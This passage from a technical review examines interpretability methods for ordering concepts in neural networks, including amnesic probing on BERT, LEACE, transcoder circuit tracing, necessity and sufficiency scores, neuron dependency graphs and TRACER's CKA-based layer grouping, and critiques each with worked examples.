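| Same type across contexts | Train a probe for "vertical" on some classes and test it on others | About 75% accuracy after training on one class per concept, and more after training on several |
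| Modular | Remove one kind of concept, such as layout, and probe for all three kinds | Layout fell to around chance, while shape and stroke mostly stayed readable |
| Causal | Remove layout and ask for the class | The predicted class still had the right layout far more often than chance |

In a harder version of the first test, colour matched the class in 99% of the training images. When colour no longer predicted the class, the pretrained encoders still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so they relied largely on the intended features.

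All five encoders failed the causal test. With layout removed, the classifier should still distinguish a dax from a blick but identify the layout correctly only a third of the time. It identified the layout much more often than that. More rounds of INLP did not help, because they lowered accuracy for every concept, including those that should have been unaffected.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that an encoder may represent atomic concepts and, separately, their combinations. The class classifier could then use the combinations while the probes use the atomic concepts. The XOR network is built this way. Its output takes s and r as inputs, while the x1 probe relies mainly on the copy.

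They also examined whether the causal structure appears in order across layers, with constituents first and the classes built from them later. At each layer, they trained probes for the constituents and a direct classifier for the 18 classes. They then combined the constituent probes' outputs into a class, so that "oval", "horizontal" and "clean" made "dax". Overall accuracy fitted the hypothesis. Constituents became recognisable in earlier layers than classes, and for most encoders the direct classifier was about as accurate as the combined probes.

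Detecting the constituents in an earlier layer than the class is weaker evidence than it looks that the network builds the class from them. An image's class determines its constituents. If the image is a dax, for example, its layout, shape and stroke are already fixed. A layer that reveals the class will therefore nearly always reveal the constituents too, so the class would rarely be detected first even if the network did not build it from them.

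Comparing predictions on individual images is a better test. If the direct classifier relies on the same information as the shape probe, it should label a dax "blick" when the probe mistakes the dax's ovals for rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick measured how well the two sets of predictions matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was low until the last layer, except perhaps in the CLIP transformer. The two kinds of classifier made mistakes at similar rates, but mostly on different images.

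They called this result inconclusive. At a layer where ovals and rectangles look alike, both classifiers have to guess, and their guesses can differ even if both depend on the same poor information. The failed causal test has several possible explanations as well:

- INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, so a concept may survive in another form.
- The main results used a single round of INLP, which removes only the most prominent direction for the concept.
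- The removal took place at the encoder's final output and not in its internal layers.
- The test judges the network and the removal tool together, so a failure could be the fault of either.

The third point seems the most serious for questions of order. Only a linear classifier, which the researchers had trained themselves, came after the removal. If a middle layer uses "oval" to help build "dax", deleting "oval" at the end of the network would not reveal this.

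### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed each of six grammatical or semantic properties from the 12-layer BERT, at inner layers as well as the final one, and measured how well it still predicted words. They began with the final layer, leaving the words visible in the input. BERT normally gets about 94% of words right when they are visible, since it mostly has to copy them from the input.

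| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
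| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries more easily than dependency labels, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal, but six cases are too few to detect anything except a strong correlation. The damage from removing dependency labels is hard to interpret because BERT has 768 activations per word, and removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Removing random directions instead did almost as much damage.

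The researchers then masked each word, as in BERT's training, so that the network had to infer it from context. Removing information about coarse parts of speech now reduced accuracy on some kinds of words far more than others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". One would expect such mistakes from a network that lacks information about what kind of word belongs in a gap.

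To find out which layers matter, Elazar and colleagues removed each property from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. For coarse parts of speech, the results depended on masking:

| Input | Where probes can read parts of speech | Where removal hurts most |
|---|---|---|
| Word visible | Every layer, with over 80% accuracy | Layer 11 |
| Word masked | Accurately only towards the last layers | Layer 3 and its neighbours, and also layer 12 |

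With the word visible, removing part-of-speech information at layer 11 lowered performance by 41 percentage points more than random removal did. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11, where the drop was 31 points. Use of the two therefore peaks at the same layer, although the pipeline claim puts parts of speech well before entities. With the word masked, the layer that matters most comes long before the layers where probes do well, so a concept can become easy to read after the layer where it matters most, as well as before it.

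Another of their experiments helps to explain these peaks. They removed part-of-speech information from one layer, then trained new probes on the layers above it. When the word was visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, so the later layers largely rebuilt the information, presumably from the word itself. Removal from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked, removal from the early layers was harder to recover from, and after removal at layer 2 later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy.

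In both settings, removing information seems to hurt most where the network cannot rebuild it. Removal at layer 11 may therefore hurt BERT more because it is the last chance to delete parts of speech before the output than because BERT uses them there. Ablation experiments in general are also difficult to interpret because other components can compensate for what was removed.

### How precisely the removal works

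All of these results depend on removing the right feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own feature alone would give it 100% accuracy. A standard probe is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of examples. If a second feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, using it widens the gap, so the trained probe gives it some weight.

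Suppose a network stores a person's profession in one unit and gender in another, and predicts the profession from the sign of the first unit. For one person the activations are (0.2, 1). A linear probe for gender should have weights (0, 1), but it learns (0.5, 1) because the two properties are correlated in its training data. Projecting out that direction turns (0.2, 1) into (−0.24, 0.12). The profession activation changes sign, so the network's answer changes, although the network never used gender.

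Kumar and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance after INLP is not reliable evidence that the network used the concept. In their experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the useful information as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

Later methods remove the concept more precisely. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activations for that label and the average for all the others. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can gain nothing from the activations if and only if their average is the same for every label. Its method, also called LEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance.

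*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The unaltered model scored 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
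|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP chose, so those two results are not evidence about grammar. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. BERT seems to use this information, but the effect is much smaller than in the original figures. For fine-grained parts of speech, the loss is between 23 and 29 points instead of about 80.

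The layer result holds up better. In *LEACE*, erasing coarse part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, with the words visible, had only a mild effect until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. This agrees with Elazar and colleagues. The effect of INLP in the same study peaked at layer 6, but INLP removed 360 dimensions while LEACE removed 17.

LEACE does so little other damage that it can also erase a concept from every layer in turn, which stops later layers from rebuilding it in a linear form. The researchers tried this with parts of speech on seven language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. In the three LLaMA models, the error rose from 0.62–0.69 to 1.73–1.96, while random erasure left it unchanged. In the largest Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies, so the model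 probably lost more than parts of speech.

Exact erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlation either. To make the averages equal, LEACE has to alter every feature that varies linearly with the label, even those that aren't part of the concept. If profession is correlated with gender in the data, erasing gender will also change the information about profession in the activations. Nonlinear information about the concept may also survive, so a small effect doesn't show that the concept goes unused.

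### Intervening on the training data

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) instead ask whether a hidden structure in the training data caused the network to represent that structure, or whether the probe learned it alone.

Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gave the starting grid, the final grid and the program's 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" or "turn right". The model never saw the grids in between. They then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

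A capable probe could work these out for itself if the activations merely recorded the actions. Jin and Rinard therefore invented an alternative world in which the same commands have different meanings. "Turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. They trained a second probe on the same activations to read the robot's state in that world, and took the difference:

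mediated accuracy = accuracy on the true states − accuracy on the alternative states

The alternative world has to be at least as easy for the probe to learn as the true one. Here the two are equally easy, because they differ only in which command does what. If the probe's success came entirely from what the probe itself learned, it should do equally well in both. If it does better in the true world, some of its success comes from what the language model learned in training.

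Mediated accuracy was positive for every probe tested, and it changed the ranking of the results. With a one-hidden-layer probe, raw accuracy was about 48% for states after 6 to 10 actions, which the model had seen as final grids of other programs, and about 52% for states after fewer or more actions, which it had never seen. Mediated accuracy was about 12 points for the first group and 4 for the second.

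The method depends on the choice of alternative. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right, the difference stayed near zero, which they attributed to the two sets of answers being nearly mirror images. The method also requires knowing the process that generates the text. They point out that nobody can say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb, so the method does not extend to parts of speech.

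Jin and Rinard's results provide limited evidence about order. They show that the training data causally affects the activations, but they don't show whether the model then uses the robot's position to choose an action. Jin and Rinard also averaged the activations over all layers, so their results don't show that any concept comes before another.

### Tracing what writes into a probe's direction

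Ablation tests a concept's later effects, whereas *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines which earlier components made the concept readable. It studies probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

A probe's score is the weighted sum θ·x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the running total that each transformer layer adds to, so anything a layer adds along θ raises the score. Palit and colleagues replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a trained approximation that expresses that part's output as the sum of a few features. Each feature has a strength and a direction. A feature with strength 2 and direction d adds 6 to the score if θ·d = 3. They also hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed so that they can trace how earlier features contribute to later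 ones. This produces a graph of the features that contribute to a probe's score on one prompt.

They also define a new measure of depth, a concept's "belief point", which is the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most over the previous layer. If the averages at four successive layers are 1, 2, 9 and 11, the belief point is the third layer, even though the score is highest at the fourth. Using the rise avoids crediting a layer with a concept it inherited from earlier layers. They also require the probe's accuracy at the belief point to be close to its peak.

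| Concept | Belief point in Gemma | Probe accuracy there | Belief point in Llama | Probe accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 1 | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | 9 | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 15 | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 14 | 90.9% |

The order is similar in the two models, except that sentiment and toxicity are swapped. But Llama's truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing, so its place at layer 1 means little.

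Palit and colleagues describe the belief point as the layer where the model is actively building the concept. Their toxicity results don't fit this description well. Probes could detect toxicity in the early layers of both models, and in Gemma the two features that best predicted the score, which respond to insults and slurs, were in the first layer. The belief point was layer 22. It marks where the signal grows fastest, which can be long after the information becomes available.

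The causal test compares two graphs for the same prompt, one leading to the probe's score and the other to the model's next word. The researchers removed features that appeared in only one graph, or in both, and recorded the probe's score and how often the next word changed. These are the results for Gemma:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
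|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-word graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a word depend on separable circuits. The first row of removals supports this conclusion for toxicity, since the score fell by more than half and no next word changed. The features cause the score, which an ordinary probe cannot establish.

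The separation is less complete than this suggests. Features were placed in the "only in the probe's graph" group because tracing had found them unimportant to the next word, so it is unsurprising that removing them did not change it. The shared features affected the toxicity score at least as much as these did, and removing them changed the next word in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, nearly all of the score depended on shared features. The experiment also compared the results only with the intact model and did not remove random features as a control. A concept that does not influence the next word may still affect later words.

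The graphs can also help check whether concepts next to each other in an order are related. Truthfulness and reasoning have adjacent belief points in Gemma, but their graphs had an average overlap below 0.07 across all pairs of layers, where 1 means identical sets of features. If reasoning were built from truthfulness, many of the features behind truthfulness should also appear in the graph for reasoning. A direct test would be to remove truthfulness at layer 14 and see whether the reasoning score at layer 15 falls more than it does after a random removal.

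## Ordering concepts by necessity and sufficiency

Another way to order concepts is by logical implication. If a network almost never predicts class T when concept C is absent, C is necessary for T. If it almost always predicts T when C is present, C is sufficient.

*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal interpretations of necessity and sufficiency. It gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. The first is naturally a causal claim, because people die without air. The second only describes which animals have spines, and would be true whatever makes spines grow. Measures that count how often concepts and classes occur together support descriptive claims like the second.

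### Four relations between a concept and a class

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) treats a concept and a class as sets of images. C is the set of images in which a classifier detects the concept, and T is the set of images that the network assigns to the class.

| Relation | What the sets look like | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| C is necessary for T | T lies inside C | An image in T but not C |
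| C is sufficient for T | C lies inside T | An image in C but not T |
| Absence of C is necessary for T | C and T do not overlap | An image in both |
| Absence of C is sufficient for T | C and T together cover every image | An image in neither |

Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and collect examples of the concept, such as red digits, along with digits in other colours.
2. Copy all the layers after the chosen one, change the final output to a yes-or-no answer, and train the copy to detect the concept. The earlier layers stay fixed.
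3. Run a separate set of unlabelled images through the network. For each image, record the original network's probability for the class and the copy's probability for the concept.
4. Count the counterexamples to each relation.

The copy can detect concepts that a linear probe would miss. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also argue that if the copy cannot detect a concept at some layer, the concept cannot have influenced the class, because the network's later layers have the same structure as the copy. But earlier layers may already have used the concept. In the XOR network, x1 cannot be inferred from the final output alone, yet flipping x1 always changes that output. As with any probe, detecting a concept with the copy doesn't show that the network uses it.

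### How the scores work

The classifiers output probabilities, so the number of counterexamples depends on a threshold, t. For necessity, an image is a counterexample if its class probability is above t and its concept probability is below 1 − t. The score combines two proportions:

P = the share of images with class probability above t whose concept probability is above 1 − t

R = the share of images with concept probability below 1 − t whose class probability is below t

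F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P tests "if T, then C", and R tests the logically equivalent "if not C, then not T". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili plot F1 for every threshold from 0 to 1 and use the area under the curve as the score. They score the other three relations the same way, after swapping C and T or replacing a probability with 1 minus itself.

They interpret 0.5 as no relation. This is correct if the two probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, because P, R and F1 then all equal t. But confident classifiers mostly give probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose a class covers 10% of images and an unrelated concept appears in 90%. P and R are then both about 0.9 at nearly every threshold, so the concept scores about 0.9 for necessity. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that accounts for how common the concept and the class are.

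### Experiments with planted clues

To test the method, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili printed the word "dog" on photographs of dogs and "cat" on photographs of cats, then trained the image classifier AlexNet to tell the animals apart. They trained the caption classifiers on photographs with shuffled pixels, so no animal was visible behind the words.

The "dog" caption scored 98% for necessity to the class "dog", measured as the area under the curve. For a second network, trained on photographs with random words, the method found no clear relation.

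They also compared their concept classifier with a linear one at AlexNet's third layer. The "cat" caption never appeared on dogs, so its absence should be both necessary and sufficient for "dog". The non-linear classifier gave scores of 78% and 89% for these relations. The linear classifier gave all four relations similar scores and so failed to recover the planted relation, apparently because it could not detect the captions at that layer.

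The 98% score doesn't show that the network used the captions, because every caption matched its animal. A network that recognised dogs by their ears could produce the same score, as long as the concept classifier could read the captions. The comparison with random words doesn't show that the network used the captions either. If the test images also had random words, the score would fall whether or not it used them.

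In a further experiment, half the photographs had the wrong caption, so each animal appeared equally often with each word. The absence of the "cat" caption still scored 96% as a necessary condition for the answer "dog". A network that ignored the captions should have answered "dog" about as often for photographs captioned "cat" as for those captioned "dog", so this is good evidence that the captions influenced the answer. Assigning captions regardless of the animal amounts to an intervention on the input, although the method never intervenes on the activations. On the same images, a measure similar to TCAV gave the wrong sign every time, suggesting that the "cat" caption made "dog" more likely.

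### Necessary but unused

With ordinary photographs, it is much harder to vary one concept and leave everything else the same. Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs as follows:

| | Fur | No fur |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as "dog" | 39 | 1 |
| Classified as something else | 21 | 39 |

Of the 40 images classified as "dog", 39 contain fur, so P is 97.5%. Of the 40 images without fur, 39 are not classified as "dog", so R is also 97.5%. If both classifiers are fully confident, fur scores 97.5% for necessity. It scores only 65% for sufficiency, because 21 of the 60 images with fur are not classified as "dog".

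If the network recognised dogs only by the shape of their snouts, all these figures would stay the same, because dogs tend to have both fur and snouts. The 97.5% describes the photographs and the network's answers to them, so it would be just as high even if removing the fur changed none of those answers.

The scores can also miss a real cause. In the XOR network, x1 is on in half the cases where the output is on and in half the cases where the output is off. All four relations score 50%, which is supposed to mean no relation, although x1 affects the output on every input.

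Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also ranked concepts by their necessity for the classes of a network that recognises places. For "soccer field", the top seven were grass, pitch, grandstand, court, person, post and goal. Three human annotators judged all seven relevant by majority vote. An earlier method, which breaks a decision into contributions from concept directions, had included "ice rink" and "telephone booth" for the same class. But soccer fields have grass whether or not the network uses it, so human judgements of relevance favour methods that measure co-occurrence. Inspecting the earlier method's concept classifiers was more revealing, because those for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded most strongly to images of dirt fields.

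### The concept decision tree

Scores for single concepts also miss combinations. If a diagnosis requires either symptoms A and B or symptoms C and D, no single symptom is necessary or sufficient. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili therefore train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about concepts, to predict the network's answer. They use only concepts that their classifiers can detect accurately. Each path through the tree defines a compound concept, such as "A and B", which they can score the same way as single concepts.

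A medical example used 16,249 knee X-rays and a network that grades osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The tree generally led to higher grades when signs of damage were present, as experts would expect. It predicts the network's grades, not the true grades, so its accuracy indicates how well the chosen concepts account for the network's output.

This hierarchy of concepts is not a causal order. Suppose the class is "red zero". A tree can test for red first or for zero first, and it gives the same answer for every image either way. Training usually puts the more informative test first, which is the test for zero if the sample contains many red sevens and the test for red if it contains many blue zeros. Changing the sample can therefore reverse the hierarchy even when the network stays the same.

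### Neuron dependency graphs

Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, look for implications between individual neurons. They convert each neuron's activation into a true-or-false value and draw an arrow from one neuron to another if the second is almost always active when the first is. The graph can also include inactive neurons and predicted classes. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, neuron 31 was nearly always active when neuron 28 was, and neuron 26 was nearly always inactive when the network predicted "even".

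The graph depends on where the researcher draws the line between active and inactive, and on how many exceptions an arrow may have. An invented example with two neurons shows why the first choice matters:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If values above 0.5 count as active, A is active on inputs 2, 3 and 4, and B is active on inputs 3 and 4, so the arrow runs from B to A. If only values above 1 count, A is active only on input 4, and the arrow runs from A to B.

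Hu and Tian found that implications extracted from training data also held on test data, in networks for images, text and code. The implications appeared only in trained networks, where they held even on random inputs. This suggests that they reflect more than patterns in the data.

Implications can also appear between neurons in two independently trained networks. These neurons cannot influence each other, so the implications must come from something the networks share, such as the input. Within a single standard layered network, neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other, so any implication between them also reflects their shared inputs.

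Hu and Tian intervened on activations to make a digit-reading network answer "2". They looked for neurons whose activity implied "2", then for the neurons that those neurons implied. They activated the second group, which they call the necessary neurons of the sufficient neurons, and report that such interventions produced the intended answers. This shows that the graph can identify groups of neurons that influence the output, but it doesn't test each arrow. Testing the arrow from neuron 28 to neuron 31 would require activating 28 alone and checking whether 31 became active.

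Hu and Tian also claim that the graph is a causal abstraction of the network, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) lists their work among studies of this kind. But a set of implications is not enough to predict how the network responds to interventions. "If 28 is active, 31 is active" does not determine whether 31 is active when 28 is inactive, so the causal model needs another rule for that case. Steering the network to a chosen class tests only some of the predictions such a model would make.

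### Why implication does not fix causal direction

Implications can run with or against the direction of causation. If a lamp needs both a switch and a battery, then the lamp being on implies that the switch is on, so the implication runs from effect to cause. If either of two switches can turn on the lamp, then a switch being on implies that the lamp is on, so the implication runs from cause to effect.

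*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes a network in which some units combine concepts from the previous layer with AND and others combine them with OR. An AND unit's weights give the probability that each earlier concept is necessary, and an OR unit's weights give the probability that each is sufficient. In both kinds of unit, computation runs from earlier layers to later ones.

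The same data can also fit several causal structures. In each of the three systems below, C and T are both on in 25% of cases, C alone is on in another 25%, and neither is on in the other 50%. C therefore scores 100% for necessity to T in all three. D is independent of the other variables, and X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| System | How often T is on after setting C to off | How often C is on after setting T to on |
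|---|---|---|
| C causes T: T is on when C and D both are; C and D are each on half the time | 0% | 50% |
| T causes C: C is on when T or D is; T is on a quarter of the time and D a third | 25% | 100% |
| X causes both: C is on when X is 2 or 3, and T when X is 3 | 25% | 50% |

Only interventions distinguish the systems. The network's wiring can show that a later layer doesn't affect an earlier one, but it doesn't rule out the third system, because information from the input can reach both values separately.

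Interventions on the input can leave the same ambiguity. To look for links between neurons, Bleher gradually changes the input so that a chosen neuron becomes less active, then tests which other neurons change significantly. This avoids unnatural activations, since the network could produce every state along the way. But in a hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, the strongest links ran in both directions between a second-layer neuron that detects one quadrant and two first-layer neurons, even though the second-layer neuron cannot influence the first layer. Moving a point out of the quadrant changed all three neurons, so the input acted as their shared cause. Networks with random weights also produced link structures of comparable size, so their size is not evidence of learning.

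Other researchers build networks in which the causal links are known. *BIRDNet* (2026) finds implications between input features, such as the activity levels of genes, and uses the resulting graph to set the network's connections. These connections are causal within the network by construction, but they don't show that one gene affects another. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) studies networks whose units either fire or stay silent, and maps them onto a causal model of how firing depends on earlier firing. The units are already binary, so the method doesn't need a cut-off for continuous activations.

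### Measuring necessity and sufficiency by intervention

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes an early test of dependence between groups of neurons. The researchers disabled two groups, X and Y, and compared the damage with that from disabling X and a random group of the same size from Y's layer, using 50 random groups in turn. Y counted as important given X only if disabling it did more damage than disabling any of the random groups. If Y affects the output only through X, disabling Y should do no further harm once X is disabled. The researchers used these comparisons to draw a graph of which groups send information to which. Unlike an implication between neurons, this is evidence from intervention, but the groups do not necessarily correspond to concepts people can name.

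Other methods define sufficiency in terms of an intervention. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would have produced the answer, among cases where the concept and the answer are both absent. If the network in the dog example ignores fur, adding fur and changing nothing else never changes its answer, so fur's probability of sufficiency is 0, although it scored 65% by co-occurrence.

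Bjøru and colleagues applied this measure to classifiers of celebrity photographs. Their method needs an assumed causal model of how concepts affect each other and a way to turn altered concepts into altered images. Its results depend on these assumptions. If the causal model includes an arrow from age to grey hair, changing someone's age may also change their hair, and the classifier may respond only to the hair. When the evidence doesn't determine the causal model's equations, the method can give a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

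*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies similar measures to sequences of measurements over time. It compares the prediction from selected parts of a sequence with the prediction after removing those parts. Suppose that, in 100 cases, the selected parts alone preserve the prediction 60 times, removing them changes it 50 times, and both happen 45 times. The measures are then:

- Probability of necessity: 45/60 = 75%. Removing the parts changes the prediction in 75% of the cases where they are enough on their own.
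- Probability of sufficiency: 45/50 = 90%. The parts are enough in 90% of the cases where removing them changes the prediction.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: 45/100 = 45%.

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) extends the combined measure from individual predictions to regions of inputs.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts, singly and in sets, from an image classifier's activations instead of altering its input as the interventions above do. They look for sets that preserve the classifier's answer when all other concepts are erased, and sets whose erasure changes the answer. Both kinds of set are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from them without losing the effect.

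Concepts need to be tested in sets as well as singly because they can substitute for each other. If either "harbour" or "bay" is enough for the classifier to answer "ship", erasing just one won't change the answer, which would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Erasing both changes the answer. Canizales and colleagues found that "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction for some ship images, which suggests that the classifier can rely on the background.

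Testing every set soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 concepts have over a million possible combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. They report evidence for this in their models, but the assumption doesn't hold for every network. For example, if a network checks whether two concepts are both present or both absent, erasing both preserves the answer, but restoring one changes it.

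Even if erasing a concept left every other concept intact, the test would not reveal the causal order of the concepts, because it changes activations at a single point in the network and records only the final answer. For example, it could show that the classifier needs both "harbour" and "water", but not whether the network used one to detect the other.

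## Ordering and grouping whole layers

Layers are easier to put in order than concepts, because a network's wiring fixes the sequence in which they run. But the wiring doesn't show which layers do distinct work, or how much a later layer depends on an earlier one. To find out, some researchers measure how similar the layers' activations are. Others remove, move or disturb layers and measure what changes.

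### How TRACER groups layers

Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, present TRACER, a method that condenses a network's layers into a small graph of "causal nodes". It works on one input at a time:

1. Make copies of the input, such as an image of a digit, and mask some features in each copy by setting them to a fixed baseline value.
2. Run the original and the copies through the network and record the activations of every layer.
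3. Measure how similar each pair of layers is.
4. Merge neighbouring layers into one node if their similarity reaches a threshold.
5. Draw links between the nodes.
6. Measure how much the masking changes each node's activations.

Step 3 uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). Two layers may have different numbers of units, so CKA doesn't compare them unit by unit. It compares which inputs have similar activations in each layer. With n inputs, each layer gets an n-by-n table, K, whose entry for two inputs is the dot product of their activations (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The formulas are:

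HSIC(K(i), K(j)) = trace( H · K(i) · H · K(j) ) / (n − 1)²

CKA(i, j) = HSIC(K(i), K(j)) / √( HSIC(K(i), K(i)) · HSIC(K(j), K(j)) )

The matrix H centres a table so that every row and column averages zero, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. CKA is in effect a correlation between the two centred tables, ranging from 0 for completely dissimilar layers to 1 for identical tables.

Neighbouring layers merge if their CKA is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses. The rule compares only neighbours, so a group can contain two layers whose CKA is below this threshold. When ε is 0.1, for example, if layers 1 and 2 score 0.92 and layers 2 and 3 also score 0.92, all three merge even if layers 1 and 3 score only 0.75.

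TRACER always links neighbouring groups of layers. It also links groups that are further apart if a layer in one is similar enough to a layer in the other.

Diallo and colleagues applied TRACER to AlexNet, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. For one digit, TRACER reduced eight recorded outputs to a chain of four nodes, which they interpret as the causal chain behind the network's decision. But each AlexNet layer takes its input only from the layer before, so the wiring already implies a chain, and the linking rule would have produced at least a chain whatever the activations were. Any extra link between distant groups would have been a mistake, because the wiring does not connect them directly, however similar they are.

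The only new information from the experiment is therefore the number of nodes, which varied with the input. Two intermediate nodes were enough for about 85% of the digits sampled, three for 99% and four for all of them. AlexNet's layers and weights are the same for every digit, so the groups describe how activations vary around a particular image more than they describe fixed parts of the network. In another test, Diallo and colleagues altered a misclassified digit until AlexNet classified it correctly. The graph was the same for both versions, so it could not explain the error.

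The effect measure in step 6 first converts a group's activations into probabilities, g, with a function called softmax:

effect = average of |g(x) − g(x′)| · KL( g(x′) ‖ g(x) )

Here x is the original input and x′ is a masked copy. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are the same. The effect measure is meant to capture the direction of an effect as well as its size, but its formula takes the absolute value of the change, which removes the direction. Softmax also discards any amount added equally to all units. The activations (1, 2) and (6, 7) both become (0.27, 0.73), so the measured effect is 0 even though the next layer receives very different numbers.

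### Similar layers with different effects

Masking pixels intervenes on the input, so it can show which pixels affect the prediction. Diallo and colleagues disturbed the pixels that each of several methods had marked as important, and AlexNet's predictions changed most often when TRACER had chosen the pixels. But no step of TRACER changes a layer. Its similarity scores can't supply a direction either, because CKA(i, j) always equals CKA(j, i), so every arrow in the graph gets its direction from the network's wiring.

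The main causal claim is that merged layers act as one cause. Diallo and colleagues' proof assumes that layers with highly similar activations are "functionally redundant" and concludes that one layer can stand in for the whole group. This doesn't follow. Suppose, for example, that a layer swaps two numbers, and the network then answers "cat" if the first number is larger and "dog" otherwise.

| Input | Before the swap | After the swap | Answer | Answer without the swap layer |
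|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | dog | cat |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | cat | dog |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | cat | dog |

Swapping the numbers leaves every dot product unchanged. For inputs 1 and 2, the dot product is 3×0 + 1×2 = 2 before the swap and 1×2 + 3×0 = 2 after it. The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is exactly 1. TRACER therefore merges the swap layer with the one before it at any threshold, even though deleting the swap layer reverses every answer.

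CKA can also make an unnecessary layer look important. If a layer scrambles some large activations that no later layer uses, its CKA with the previous layer may be low even though deleting the layer would not change the network's output.

The problem also appears in real networks. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed single layers from the language model Qwen3-8B and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text. Removing the most redundant layer according to CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 6.6% for a randomly chosen layer and 2.5% for the best choice. Removing three layers chosen using CKA raised it by 24.3%, compared with 17.2% for three random layers. These results show that similar activations don't guarantee that a layer is dispensable, but they don't show that CKA is worse than chance in general, because Garcia tried only one random choice each time.

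### The compressed networks

Diallo and colleagues also used the groupings to design three smaller networks for recognising digits, each based on the groupings that covered a certain share of the digits.

| Network | Digits covered | Parameters | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | 11.7 million | 46.8 MB | 99.64% |
| C3 | 100% | 11.5 million | 46.3 MB | 99.64% |
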